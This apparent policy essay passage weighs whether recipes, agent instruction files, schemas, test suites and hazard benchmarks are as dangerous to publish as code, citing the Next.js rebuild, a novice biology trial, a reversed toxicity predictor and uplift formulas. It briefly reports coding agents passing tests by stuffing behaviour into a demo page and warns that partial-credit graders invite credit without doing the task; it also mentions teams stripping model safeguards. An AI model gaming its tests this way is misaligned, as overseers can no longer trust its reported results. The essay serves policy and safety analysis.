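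The Qwen model scored 26.7% on the AIME before the training and 50.0% after it. The "Wait" technique raised this to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's model. On doctoral-level science questions, however, the trained model scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

The selection of questions mattered most. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions at random or by a single criterion, AIME scores were about 30 points lower on average than with their three criteria combined. Training on all 59,000 questions gave no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000. A reader who knows the three criteria has the main result, even without the code.

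But the recipe was cheap only because others had already paid to develop the models it relied on. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that 1,000 examples are enough because the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. Without a strong public model to start from and another model to write the solutions, the same instructions would have achieved very little. The model that wrote the solutions was easy to replace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, that used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead.

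### Text files that work as programs

With AI agents, a reader may not need to convert a recipe into code. As in the software-repair example, a program connects the agent's model to its tools. It gives the model instructions, carries out each tool request and adds the result to the text the model reads, until the model stops or runs out of time.

The instructions can come from an ordinary text file in plain English. Like source code, the file does nothing without an interpreter, which here is the agent. Changing the instructions changes how the same program behaves.

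A filter that blocks code file extensions would allow this file because it is a text document. Searching it for hidden code would not help either, since there may be none. In terms of the four meanings of format, the file type is text, but anyone with a suitable agent can run it.

Fang and colleagues seem to have recognised that a written method can be as good as the code. They reported the length of their agent's program and named the framework it used, but for ethical reasons they withheld the prompt from the public version of their paper and offered it on request. The prompt was 1,056 tokens of English, roughly a page or two, so a rule against executable files would have allowed them to publish it.

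A text file is still a less dependable program than ordinary code. GPT-4 failed on most individual attempts even with good descriptions, and the same text can affect different models in different ways. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues tried a second set-up that stopped agents from finishing early and told them to work in small steps. The score for o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because they changed the program and the instructions together, the effect of the wording alone is unclear. If the agent uses a hosted model, the company running the model may also refuse the task or notice what the user is doing, which cannot happen with a program on the user's own computer.

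A rule could try to cover these files based on how easily someone can use them, as BIS does for gun designs that need "minimal" manipulation. An instruction file would probably meet that test, because the user only has to start the agent. But so would any procedure clear enough for an agent to follow, including the methods section of a well-written paper. To avoid restricting them all, officials would have to consider what the instructions achieve, which would make the rule capability-based.

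### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The main objection to the argument is that people cannot write down everything they know. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is learned through practice and difficult to put into words, such as how to recognise by eye that a dish of cells is unhealthy. If a method depends on it, even an honest and detailed recipe is incomplete, and a better coding system can't supply the rest.

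*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial that bears on this question. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, from June to August 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goals but had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves.

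The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

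The low success rate in both groups matters more to the argument about recipes than the difference between the groups. Everyone could read published protocols and watch demonstrations, and nobody had to buy equipment, yet 94% did not complete the sequence, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Software has no similar barrier, because someone who downloads a working program can usually run it within an hour.

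Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text. Watching an expert at work is close to what Bostrom calls a template. A rule about code and documents would not cover videos.

However, a lack of tacit knowledge does not explain all the failures. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on practical skill that people usually learn from a mentor, but 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group managed it. Far more people failed at assembling DNA, where the AI models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. A better model could correct those errors because they are errors in written information.

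The trial makes a very large benefit from AI unlikely for these novices and these models, but a small one is quite possible. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

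Real attackers could do better or worse than the participants. They would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which the trial provided, but they might have relevant training or more than eight weeks. Newer models have also replaced those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Where the argument holds

Software research also involves unwritten knowledge, as the gap between DeepSeek's published algorithm and its results shows, but programmers can usually recover it by trial and error. The training run for s1 took less than half an hour, and an agent can test and revise a program many times in a day, particularly with a test suite that specifies what the program should do. Trial and error is harder in a laboratory, where cells take days to grow, a failed attempt uses up materials, and the person doing the work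 may not know which step went wrong.

The argument is therefore strongest for software tools, including those for attacking computer systems. If a group publishes a detailed method for such a tool but withholds the code, capable readers will probably have a working version soon. Withholding the code may still stop people who have neither the skill nor a good enough agent, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, but there are fewer such people as agents improve. To delay anyone else, the group would also have to leave the important choices out of the text, and *DAPO* suggests that even this may delay them by only a few months.

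How much a written recipe for an AI model helps depends largely on whether it starts from an existing model. Instructions for fine-tuning a public model are nearly as useful as the code. Few organisations can afford to follow a recipe for training a frontier model from scratch, but that is because computing power is expensive, and withholding the code adds little further protection.

Biology involves both situations. Training a model to predict the effects of mutations is software work, so a written method should be nearly as good as the code. Making an organism also requires materials and practical skill, and evidence from novices suggests that most people with only a written method would be far from succeeding. The federal policy of July 2026 similarly exempts purely computational research until somebody plans to create the agent.

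This line could move if machines do more of the practical work, as 3D printers already do for some gun parts. Hong and colleagues did not test AI models connected to automated laboratory equipment, and they caution that their results may not apply to such a system. If such a system worked reliably, a written biology protocol would also be close to a program.

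## Schemas and tests: files that say what a working system must do

While a recipe gives the steps for producing a result, schemas and tests describe the result itself. They do nothing on their own, but both can be sensitive because deciding what a working system must do is often a large part of the research, and AI systems have become good at searching for something that meets a stated requirement.

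### What a schema gives away

A schema can show which variables its makers thought worth recording, how they label outcomes, and how the components of a system connect.

The API of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is a harmless example from software. Customers' programs use it to control Cloudflare's services through more than 2,500 endpoints, each an operation that a program can request. Cloudflare (2026) estimates that describing every endpoint to an AI model as a separate tool would take over two million tokens. Someone who read all the descriptions would learn what the service can do and what information each request needs. They could write a program that uses the service, or start on a rival service that accepts the same requests, but they would not learn how Cloudflare carries out any of those requests.

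Suppose agricultural researchers publish the schema of a dataset on failed harvests, without the data. The column headings include rainfall in the two weeks after flowering, soil temperature at planting and the previous crop. The schema also defines a failed harvest as one that yields less than half the field's five-year average. Another team would get a definition of failure that may have taken several attempts to settle. It would also learn that these researchers look at rainfall in those two weeks instead of the whole season, but not how much rain is too little.

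In a dangerous field, headings like these could create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard by showing which few measurements are worth making. But the headings are much less sensitive than the functional data that the Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict, because a virologist would learn from a heading like "effect of change" only that somebody had measured the effect.

Many schemas reveal nothing of value. Some follow a public standard or contain only generic fields, such as an identifier, a date and a label. A schema with hundreds of fields covering everything anyone could measure doesn't show which ones mattered. The tool schema in the software-repair example is probably harmless too, since any competent programmer would guess that the agent needs to search files and run programs. But if the group's success depended on an unusual kind of analysis and the schema had an entry for it,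 the name and inputs of that tool might reveal the main idea.

### Rebuilding a program from its tests

A simple software test gives a program an input and specifies the output it should return. A test of a calendar program might enter 31 January and ask for the date one month later. The expected answer could be the last day of February or a day early in March, and the documentation may never mention which. A suite of several thousand tests settles several thousand such questions, so an AI agent can use it as a specification:

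1. The agent writes code for one feature.
2. It runs the tests for that feature.
3. It reads which tests failed and what the program should have returned.
4. It changes the code and repeats the process until the tests pass.

Cloudflare did something like this in February 2026 with Next.js, a popular website framework maintained by its competitor Vercel. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (Faulkner, February 24) reports that one engineer began on February 13 and directed Anthropic's Claude through more than 800 sessions. In under a week, the new version, called vinext, covered 94% of Next.js's interface. Using the model cost about $1,100. Cloudflare had tried to rebuild Next.js once before and failed.

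The engineer copied tests directly from the Next.js project. These gave the team a specification it could "verify against mechanically". When a test failed, the engineer gave Claude the error message and let it try again. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the Next.js tests run to 308,000 lines, compared with about 194,000 for the program's core and 67,000 for vinext.

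The cost and duration are Cloudflare's own figures, which press reports such as InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) repeat. The $1,100 doesn't include the engineer's time, or the years that Vercel's developers spent writing the tests. Faulkner calls vinext experimental, and the customer Cloudflare names was using it on a beta site. Vercel's chief executive criticised vinext's security, and Gergely thought the criticism fair. A test suite written to check features may not catch security flaws.

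The rebuild also relied on more than tests. Faulkner lists four conditions: a well-documented target already covered in the model's training data, a comprehensive test suite, an existing build tool that did much of the hard work, and a capable enough model. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of them had been missing. Next.js is also open source, and Claude sometimes read its internal code to track down a bug. The case therefore does not fully support the claim by the programmer Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, that a comprehensive test suite is "enough" to rebuild any open-source library from scratch.

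### Projects that considered closing their tests

Willison was commenting on an apparent reaction to the rebuild. The developers of tldraw, a drawing library with public source code but a paid licence for commercial use, had posted a joke proposal to move their tests to a private repository. Willison first reported this as a real decision, then added a correction. A second proposal, to translate the source code into Traditional Chinese to confuse AI agents, was also a joke. The maintainer explained that moving the tests would slow development, and that the company's value was in its product decisions, regardless of how the code was written.

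Other people still took the idea seriously. Gergely calls private tests an obvious response for companies that sell services based on open-source software. O'Nolan writes in *Open Source in the age of AI* that maintainers have for some time resisted copying by using restrictive licences or keeping parts of their work private, "like the test suite". O'Nolan founded the publishing platform Ghost and says Substack copied significant parts of its code.

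The usual precedent is SQLite, a database engine that anyone may use for any purpose. Its developers keep one large test suite proprietary and sell licences to it. They wrote the first code for that suite in 2008, so it was not a reaction to AI. They wrote it partly because makers of aircraft electronics, who had rigorous testing standards, were interested in SQLite. For most everyday work, the developers use a second suite, which is in the public domain and has 51,445 distinct test cases.

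These projects are all worried about competitors, and a competitor's copy of a drawing library endangers nobody. But the same mechanism would apply to a group that withheld a dangerous program and published all its tests. Closing tldraw's tests protects little because its code is already public. The group would have more to lose from publishing its tests, since others could use them to rebuild the secret program.

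### How much the tests add

The Next.js case can't separate the effect of the tests from that of the documentation and source code. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, came closer with an experiment at Microsoft. They gave coding agents a working data table, a component that lets a website's users sort and select rows, and asked for an equivalent in a different framework. The agents could study the original in all 18 runs. In 12 of them they could also use a suite of 222 tests, but they saw only each test's name and whether it passed, not how it worked.

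In the six runs without access to the suite, the agents' versions passed between 148 and 189 of the tests when the researchers scored them afterwards. With access, 11 of the 12 versions passed 221 or 222. The other passed 161, in a run where the agent never used the suite. The experiment covered only one task and two agents, but the difference is large and came from very little information.

The researchers had asked the agents for a library that other programmers could reuse. In seven of the 12 runs with access, parts of the library were missing or did nothing, because the agent had put the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page. That is a serious fault in a commercial product, but someone who wanted a harmful tool for their own use might not mind, as long as it worked.

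Tests also contain information that is hard for an agent to recreate. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to turn the tests for each of 165 open-source programs into a plain-language specification, typically about 5,600 words long. They then gave other agents only the specification, with no internet access, and asked them to write the program and, as a separate task, a test suite for it.

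The agents were much better at writing programs than at writing tests. Averaged across six models, their programs passed 82% of the original tests, and those by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 92.7%. To measure the test suites, the researchers made about 74 altered copies of each program, each breaking one requirement, and counted how many the new tests caught. The best suites, by Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5%. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol also run the original program raised the share its tests caught only from 37.7% to 38.1%, and the researchers tried this with no other model.

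The two results have different implications for publication rules. The first suggests that withholding tests achieves little if researchers publish a sufficiently detailed description, since the agents rebuilt most of each program from text alone. The programs are open source, though, so the models may have seen some of the code in training. The second suggests that a good test suite is a real help to someone who otherwise has only a description, because an agent working alone often can't tell which parts of its program are wrong.

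The researchers revised the study's descriptions repeatedly until each one covered what the tests required, and few authors publish descriptions that complete. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, the share of altered copies that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Ordinary documentation evidently leaves out much of what the tests contain.

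The comparison changes if the program is available. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the earlier benchmark from which Egashira and colleagues took their programs, used an AI agent with full access to the source code of 200 programs to write tests for them. In a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the lines of code on average, and the developers' own tests ran 56.8%. A test can run a line without catching an error in it, but anyone who has the code can probably produce a usable set of tests.

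In May 2026, other agents tried to rebuild each program in *ProgramBench* from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. None fully succeeded, and the best model passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. Those models are no longer the strongest. The two benchmarks also gave agents different information and reported different measures, so the higher scores in October don't show how much the better specifications contributed.

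### Tests as rewards

An agent that uses a test suite as a specification improves one program, and the model behind it stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the test changes the model. The loop has five steps:

1. The developer gives the model a task.
2. The model makes several attempts at it.
3. A grader, which may be a test suite, an answer key or another model, gives each attempt a score, called the reward.
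4. A training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones and less likely to produce the others.
5. The process repeats with the next task, usually many thousands of times.

No step requires anyone to know how to do the task. DeepSeek used the same loop in training R1. This matters for a publication rule because a file that only checks whether the task was done can help train a model to do it.

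The loop has practical limits, and some of them follow from the arithmetic. With DeepSeek's algorithm, a task teaches the model nothing if every attempt receives the same score, which is why *DAPO* dropped such questions. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the grader only reports success or failure, then the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains at least one of each is

1 − *p*^G − (1 − *p*)^G.

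If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 81%. If it succeeds on one in a thousand, the chance is under 2%, and nearly all the computing is wasted. A pass-or-fail test is therefore of little use for teaching a model something it almost never gets right.

Partial credit can get round this. If the grader runs 20 checks and the reward is the share that pass, an attempt that passes five will score higher than one that passes three, so the model can improve before it has ever succeeded. A more detailed test therefore gives the model more to learn from, but also more ways to collect credit without doing the task. Ma and colleagues observed something similar in agents that were not being trained, when work received a perfect score even though a library had gone unused.

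The grader also has to be fast and cheap to run. Training on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and ten passes through the set, takes 160,000 scores. A computer can run that many short software tests in about a day. If each score depended on whether cells grew in a dish, almost nobody could do the same training. Tests in software and mathematics make good rewards for this reason, while most tests of practical laboratory work do not.

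Someone who wants to train a model this way also needs enough computing power and either the model's weights or a company willing to train it for them. A published test is most useful to people who already have these, such as a well-funded group with an open model, and helps a person with a laptop and a chatbot subscription very little.

### A toxicity predictor turned round

In the cases so far, the person using the test and the people who made it both want an output that passes. But a test that measures how harmful something is can also guide a search for the most harmful result.

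Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Some of them worked at an American company that used a generative model to propose new drug molecules. Other models scored each proposal, rewarding predicted medical effects and penalising predicted toxicity. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to a conference on possible misuse of new technology. To prepare, the researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity.

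Running on the company's own server, the system took less than six hours to produce 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold the researchers had chosen. They included several known chemical warfare agents, among them nerve agents, none of which had been in the training data. The system also predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than the known agents.

The 40,000 molecules were predictions, and nobody made or tested any of them. A predictive model can be badly wrong about compounds unlike those it learned from, and the researchers did not examine whether anyone could manufacture what the system proposed. Known agents reappeared in the results, which suggests that the predictions were not meaningless but doesn't show how many of the other candidates would work. As in biology, making a dangerous agent also requires materials, skill and equipment.

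The researchers outlined their work but did not publish the new molecules. They observed that they could delete the files but not the knowledge of how to produce them again. In Bostrom's terms, withholding the list kept the specific details private but not the idea, which any reader of the commentary now has. The researchers accepted this risk because they thought their field had hardly considered the danger. They also pointed out that their toxicity data came from a public source and that similar generative software was freely available, so keeping their own system private would give only limited protection.

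Most tests are harder to reverse than this one. The toxicity predictor gave every candidate a number, so the search could always rank two molecules by toxicity. A test that only sorts products into safe and unsafe guides a reversed search much less, because most unsafe products are merely defective. Reversal also requires a way to generate candidates, which the company already had.

Parts of the test suite in the software-repair example could also be used to attack programs. To confirm that a repair removes a flaw, a script has to show that the flaw was there, most reliably by triggering it. The script counts the repair as successful when its attack stops working. Someone who ran the same script on an unrepaired program would have a small working attack, and could use the result as a reward for an agent that finds more. Under rules based on file type, the suite looks like supporting material,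 but parts of it may be more dangerous than the agent.

### Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge

Researchers testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon have to write questions about weapons or closely related subjects, and then decide whether to publish the questions.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a filtered set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The team needed a public benchmark so that other researchers could develop ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models and use the same test to check whether the removal had worked.

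They made the questions safer to release by asking about knowledge that is related to hazardous work or necessary for it, rather than about the more dangerous details. They assumed that a model lacking this knowledge would also lack those details. Experts removed questions they considered too sensitive, and the team checked the rest against US export controls. The team also put a collection of biology papers, which others could use to practise making a model forget, behind a request form. The papers had already been published separately, so the restriction applied only to the selection.

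The filtering makes the benchmark a less direct measure, because a model may answer the published questions well and still be unable to help with the steps that the experts removed. The earlier results on filtered training data also suggest that removing one kind of knowledge doesn't guarantee that related abilities decline as much.

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice with the *Virology Capabilities Test*. Its 322 questions, many with images, are meant to measure virologists' tacit knowledge by asking how to solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, since superseded, scored 43.8%.

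This test measured knowledge of practical detail, so a filter like the one for WMDP would have defeated its purpose. The questions and answers together would also have formed a small troubleshooting guide, written by specialists, for exactly the problems that stop novices. The team therefore shared the questions with selected organisations instead of posting them publicly.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, said in its *Approach to Evaluations* (2024) that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results. In May 2024 it reported how several models had answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. The same month it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source. A rule based on file type would have allowed publication of the questions, which are text, but would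 probably have restricted Inspect, which is executable code.

Some of this secrecy is meant to keep test scores meaningful rather than to prevent danger. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, publishes some of its tasks but keeps most private, mainly because public tasks can end up in the data companies use to train new models. A high score may then only mean that the model has seen the answers. Keeping tasks private for this reason is just as useful when a test covers harmless office work.

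### The case for publishing tests

The main objection to closed tests is that outsiders cannot check claims about safety. If a developer announces that a model failed a test of dangerous skills, readers who cannot see the questions have to take the developer's or the evaluator's word that the test was hard enough, that the graders made no mistakes and that the developer tried properly to get good performance out of the model.

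SQLite is an ordinary case of this trust. *TH3*, SQLite's description of its closed test suite, says that the developers run the suite on several platforms before every release and that all users therefore benefit from it. But users who want to repeat the tests have to buy a licence. This seems acceptable because SQLite itself is public, its developers have a long record, and anyone can run the other suite. A company reporting on its own unreleased model may offer none of these assurances.

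Tests also contain errors that outsiders are good at finding. Yang and colleagues checked their generated tests against a program that did nothing useful. The program passed 18.5% of the tests on average before they added automatic quality checks and 3.7% afterwards, so they removed the tests it still passed. An evaluator who made the same mistake with a secret test could report falsely reassuring or alarming results for years before anyone noticed.

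A second objection is that many tests measure an ability without teaching it. This is true, including of most multiple-choice questions, and it would be a mistake to restrict benchmarks merely because their subject sounds alarming. General virology questions with well-known answers, for example, are no more useful to an attacker than a textbook's contents page.

But the objection has less force for a test that a machine can run thousands of times. A coach can use a stopwatch to compare training methods, and reinforcement learning does much the same thing very quickly. It then matters little whether the test explains anything to a human reader.

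Evaluators can meet some of the demand for openness without releasing everything. They can publish sample questions, how they chose and scored the rest, and the results of experts who took the same test. They can let vetted replicators see the full set. They can also run other people's models on a private server and return the scores. Ma and colleagues' agents needed only test names and pass marks to reach a nearly perfect score, so a server that reports every result separately may reveal most of what the hidden tests contain. Reporting only an overall score, and limiting how often anyone can request it, reveals much less.

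### Automatic scoring, detailed feedback and answers

If a test covers a dangerous subject, whether it is safe to publish depends mostly on three properties. Automatic scoring lets someone use the test at scale, as a reward or to guide a search. Detailed feedback shows where an attempt went wrong, or which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Included answers can help even someone who reads the test without running it.

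| Test | Automatic scoring? | Feedback | Answers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next.js test suite | Yes | Each behaviour, with the expected result | Yes |
| Hidden suite in *Building to the Test* | Yes | Name and pass or fail for each behaviour | No |
| Toxicity predictor | Yes | A number for every candidate | No, but it can score any proposal |
| WMDP | Yes | Right or wrong for each question | Yes, after filtering |
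| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Right or wrong for each question | Yes, but not public |
| Laboratory trial with novices | No | Progress through the tasks, over weeks | Not applicable |

The answers to the Virology Capabilities Test are worth protecting, and removing them would make the test considerably safer to share. This would not work for the toxicity predictor, which contained no answers. The researchers could still use it to generate thousands of candidates because it gave a detailed score to anything they submitted. The virology test would make a poor reward for training a model, since it has only 322 fixed questions and the model could memorise them.

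An official can learn almost nothing about these properties from a file's type. A multiple-choice benchmark with its answers may be a plain table, a grader may be a short script, and a predictor may be a file of weights. The official also can't tell from the file type whether someone can reverse the score, or whether the program the tests describe is already public.

The group with the software-repair agent could divide its suite this way. The checks that a repaired program still works are ordinary tests that would help others who write repair tools. The scripts that trigger the flaws score repairs automatically, but they also contain working attacks, so the group might keep them under managed access, at least until maintainers fix the flaws in the versions people use. Outside researchers could then confirm that the agent's repairs don't break anything, but without access to the scripts they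 would have to take the group's word that the repairs remove the flaws.

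## How the risk of an artifact is assessed

Before the software-repair group decides what to do with its scripts, agent code and recipe, it needs some estimate of how much harm each would add. Published frameworks for making such estimates differ in detail but ask much the same questions. In a sensible order, they are:

1. What harm could someone do with the artifact? "Cyberattacks" is too broad to assess, while "breaking into hospital servers that lack the latest repairs" is specific enough to check.
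2. Which actors might do it?
3. What can they already get from publications, existing tools and their own expertise?
4. What does this artifact add?
5. What would it cost them, in skill, time and money, to convert it into a working capability?
6. What does it add in combination with other public items?
7. What do defenders gain from it?
8. Can anyone undo the release if the assessment turns out to be wrong?

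*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes six similar steps for openly released models, the last of which is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. It found many earlier studies incomplete by this standard. Their findings could still be correct, but they were not enough on their own to show that open models had added any risk. The paper also found little added risk for one kind of misuse and considerable added risk for another. An assessor who skipped the first question and asked whether open models were "risky" in general would miss that difference.

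The last question is usually the easiest, since nobody can recall a published paper or program, any more than published weights. Waiting keeps a choice open that publishing removes, though it also keeps defenders waiting. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which let vetted security partners test it first, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. (Z.AI developed the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.)

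### The actors who gain most

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it themselves. For a paper on attacking networks, an intelligence agency is probably above that zone, and someone who has never programmed is below it.

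Who benefits most from a published artifact depends on what it is. A paper's central insight most helps highly capable people who had nearly reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and weights most help people who can't afford to train the model. Withholding code therefore obstructs some actors and hardly affects others, a difference that is lost if an assessment treats attackers as a single group.

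Some attackers read research. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) recount in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that al-Qaeda began an anthrax programme in 2001 after one of its leaders studied Western scientific publications. It set up a basic laboratory but never carried out the large-scale attack it intended. The number of hostile readers is a poor measure of the danger, because the publications helped to start the programme but did not remove every obstacle.

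One group of actors can also make an artifact easier for another to use. Tse and colleagues divide the potential users of an open model into ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with modest computing power, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Ordinary users may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but they don't need to if a professional team has already done so and posted the result. As with the printed source code in Karn's case, one person can do the conversion for everybody.

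### The estimate as a formula

An assessor can combine the answers like this:

added harm = Σ [*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*] − *D*

The symbol Σ means that the assessor does the calculation in brackets for each group of actors and adds up the results.

| Term | Meaning | How well anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of people in the group who would attempt the harm in a given period | Poorly, because people hide their intentions |
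| *p*₀ | Chance that each succeeds with what is already available | Sometimes well, in trials |
| *p*₁ | Chance that each succeeds with the artifact as well | Sometimes well, but results date quickly |
| *h* | Average harm from one success | Fairly well for common crimes, poorly for rare disasters |
| *D* | Harm that defenders prevent because they have the artifact | Very poorly, because it means counting attacks that never happened |

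The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the uplift. Conversion cost has no separate symbol because *p*₁ already includes its effect: fewer people succeed with an artifact that demands more skill and time. To avoid counting defence twice, *p*₁ should be estimated as if defenders had not yet responded to the release. *D* then covers what defenders achieve with the artifact beyond what they would have achieved without it.

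*D* can be large for software, because a developer can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. The simple remedy was to replace the locks building by building, so publication helped defenders much less. They expect much AI misuse to be similarly hard to fix, because it exploits social habits, such as recognising people by their voices, that a software update can't change.

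Shevlane and Dafoe's formula covers only security. It leaves out the wider benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which they accept may outweigh the added misuse. A positive result is therefore not enough to justify withholding an artifact.

Researchers can test uplift more directly than the other terms, by giving an artifact to some participants and not to others. But the laboratory trial with novices could not show whether AI models had raised or lowered the novices' chances of success. *N* is even harder to estimate, because researchers can't survey people who plan attacks.

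In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a fuller version of the formula for one danger, an epidemic started deliberately by a lone attacker or very small group. The model sorts people by scientific training. It then estimates how many have the technical ability to start an epidemic, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many would try, how likely an attempt is to spread disease, and how many people would die.

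Multiplying many uncertain numbers gives a very uncertain answer. In a scenario where future AI systems coach attackers, the upper end of Righetti's 90% interval for expected annual deaths was about 250 times the lower end. The exercise can still show which premises experts disagree about, which a single verdict of "high risk" would not. Righetti cites a 2025 document from NIST, the US standards agency, as an example of applying such methods to decisions about AI development.

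### A worked example on conversion cost

The numbers in this example are imaginary. Suppose 1,000 hostile people want to use the software-repair group's work to break into computers over the next year, and every success does the same damage. If the group publishes nothing, 2 of them succeed, and if it publishes the recipe and the code, 12 do. Publishing both therefore adds 10 successes, or 1,000 × (0.012 − 0.002).

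If the group publishes the recipe and withholds the code, the benefit depends on how many attackers can turn the recipe into a program.

| | Expensive conversion | Cheap conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Successes with the recipe alone | 3 | 10 |
| Successes with the recipe and the code | 12 | 12 |
| Added successes that withholding the code prevents | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

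The recipe and the code are the same in both columns, and only the readers' tools differ. As AI coding systems improve, the second column becomes more realistic for software.

So far the example leaves out *D*. Suppose maintainers who have the code can repair enough software to stop 7 of the 12 successes. Full release then leaves 5, which is 3 more than if the group had published nothing. If conversion takes a lot of resources and maintainers with only the recipe can stop 1 of the 3 successes, publishing the recipe alone leaves 2, so withholding the code is clearly the better choice.

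This can reverse when the recipe is easy to turn into a program. Attackers who expect to profit will probably rebuild the program, while unpaid maintainers may not find the time. If 10 attackers succeed with the recipe and maintainers still stop only 1, 9 successes remain, compared with 5 after full release, so withholding the code would have made matters worse. If maintainers rebuilt the program as readily as attackers did, the result could easily go the other way, so the group needs to estimate how much work the conversion would take for both.

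### Items that are harmless separately

An artifact that adds no risk by itself may add a lot when combined with something else. To continue the example, suppose the recipe alone raises the number of successes from 2 to 3, and the test suite alone leaves it at 2. With both, attackers can have an AI agent rebuild the program and check it against the tests, and 8 succeed. Together the artifacts add 6 successes, which is 5 more than the sum of what each adds alone.

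The order of publication affects the assessment. The recipe adds 6 successes if the tests are already public, and the tests add 5 if the recipe is already public. If two groups assess the two artifacts in the same week, each could reasonably approve its own artifact.

Tse and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Developers can leave a dangerous subject out of a model's training data, but the model may still be able to use information on that subject if someone supplies it later, for instance from a collection of documents. The model and each of the documents might pass a review on their own.

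*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) raises the same concern about biological tools, saying their risk changes fundamentally when people connect them to general-purpose AI that can plan, or build them into agents that automate repeated improvements. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design or experimental planning, especially when agents operate them, and gives less attention to many tools for classification and quality control.

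An assessor can list what an attacker would still lack after obtaining an artifact and then look for those pieces, since nobody can check the artifact against everything else that is public. For the software-repair recipe, the missing pieces would include a capable model, a program to connect the model to its tools, and some way of testing the results. Versions of all of these are already available.

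### Today's knowledge or tomorrow's

The resources already available to attackers change over time, and people disagree about which date to use for comparison. Researchers who want to publish often argue that another group will soon publish the same result, so their artifact adds almost nothing to what will be public next year.

Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, because they want researchers to ask themselves what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Suppose five groups have each built the same program, and each expects the others to publish it. Each can conclude that its own release adds no harm, but if all five publish, all 10 extra successes in the example still happen.

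The opposing view is that restraint achieves little if somebody else publishes anyway. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* argues that if other countries that can build such models don't restrict the weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

The right view seems to depend on who is deciding. A conference or a government can set a rule for many groups, so it should ask Shevlane and Dafoe's question. A single group controls only its own release. If it knows that a rival will publish an equivalent program in six months, withholding the code might prevent about half of the 9 successes in the expensive case. That benefit is smaller but still real, and the delay gives maintainers time to prepare if somebody warns them.

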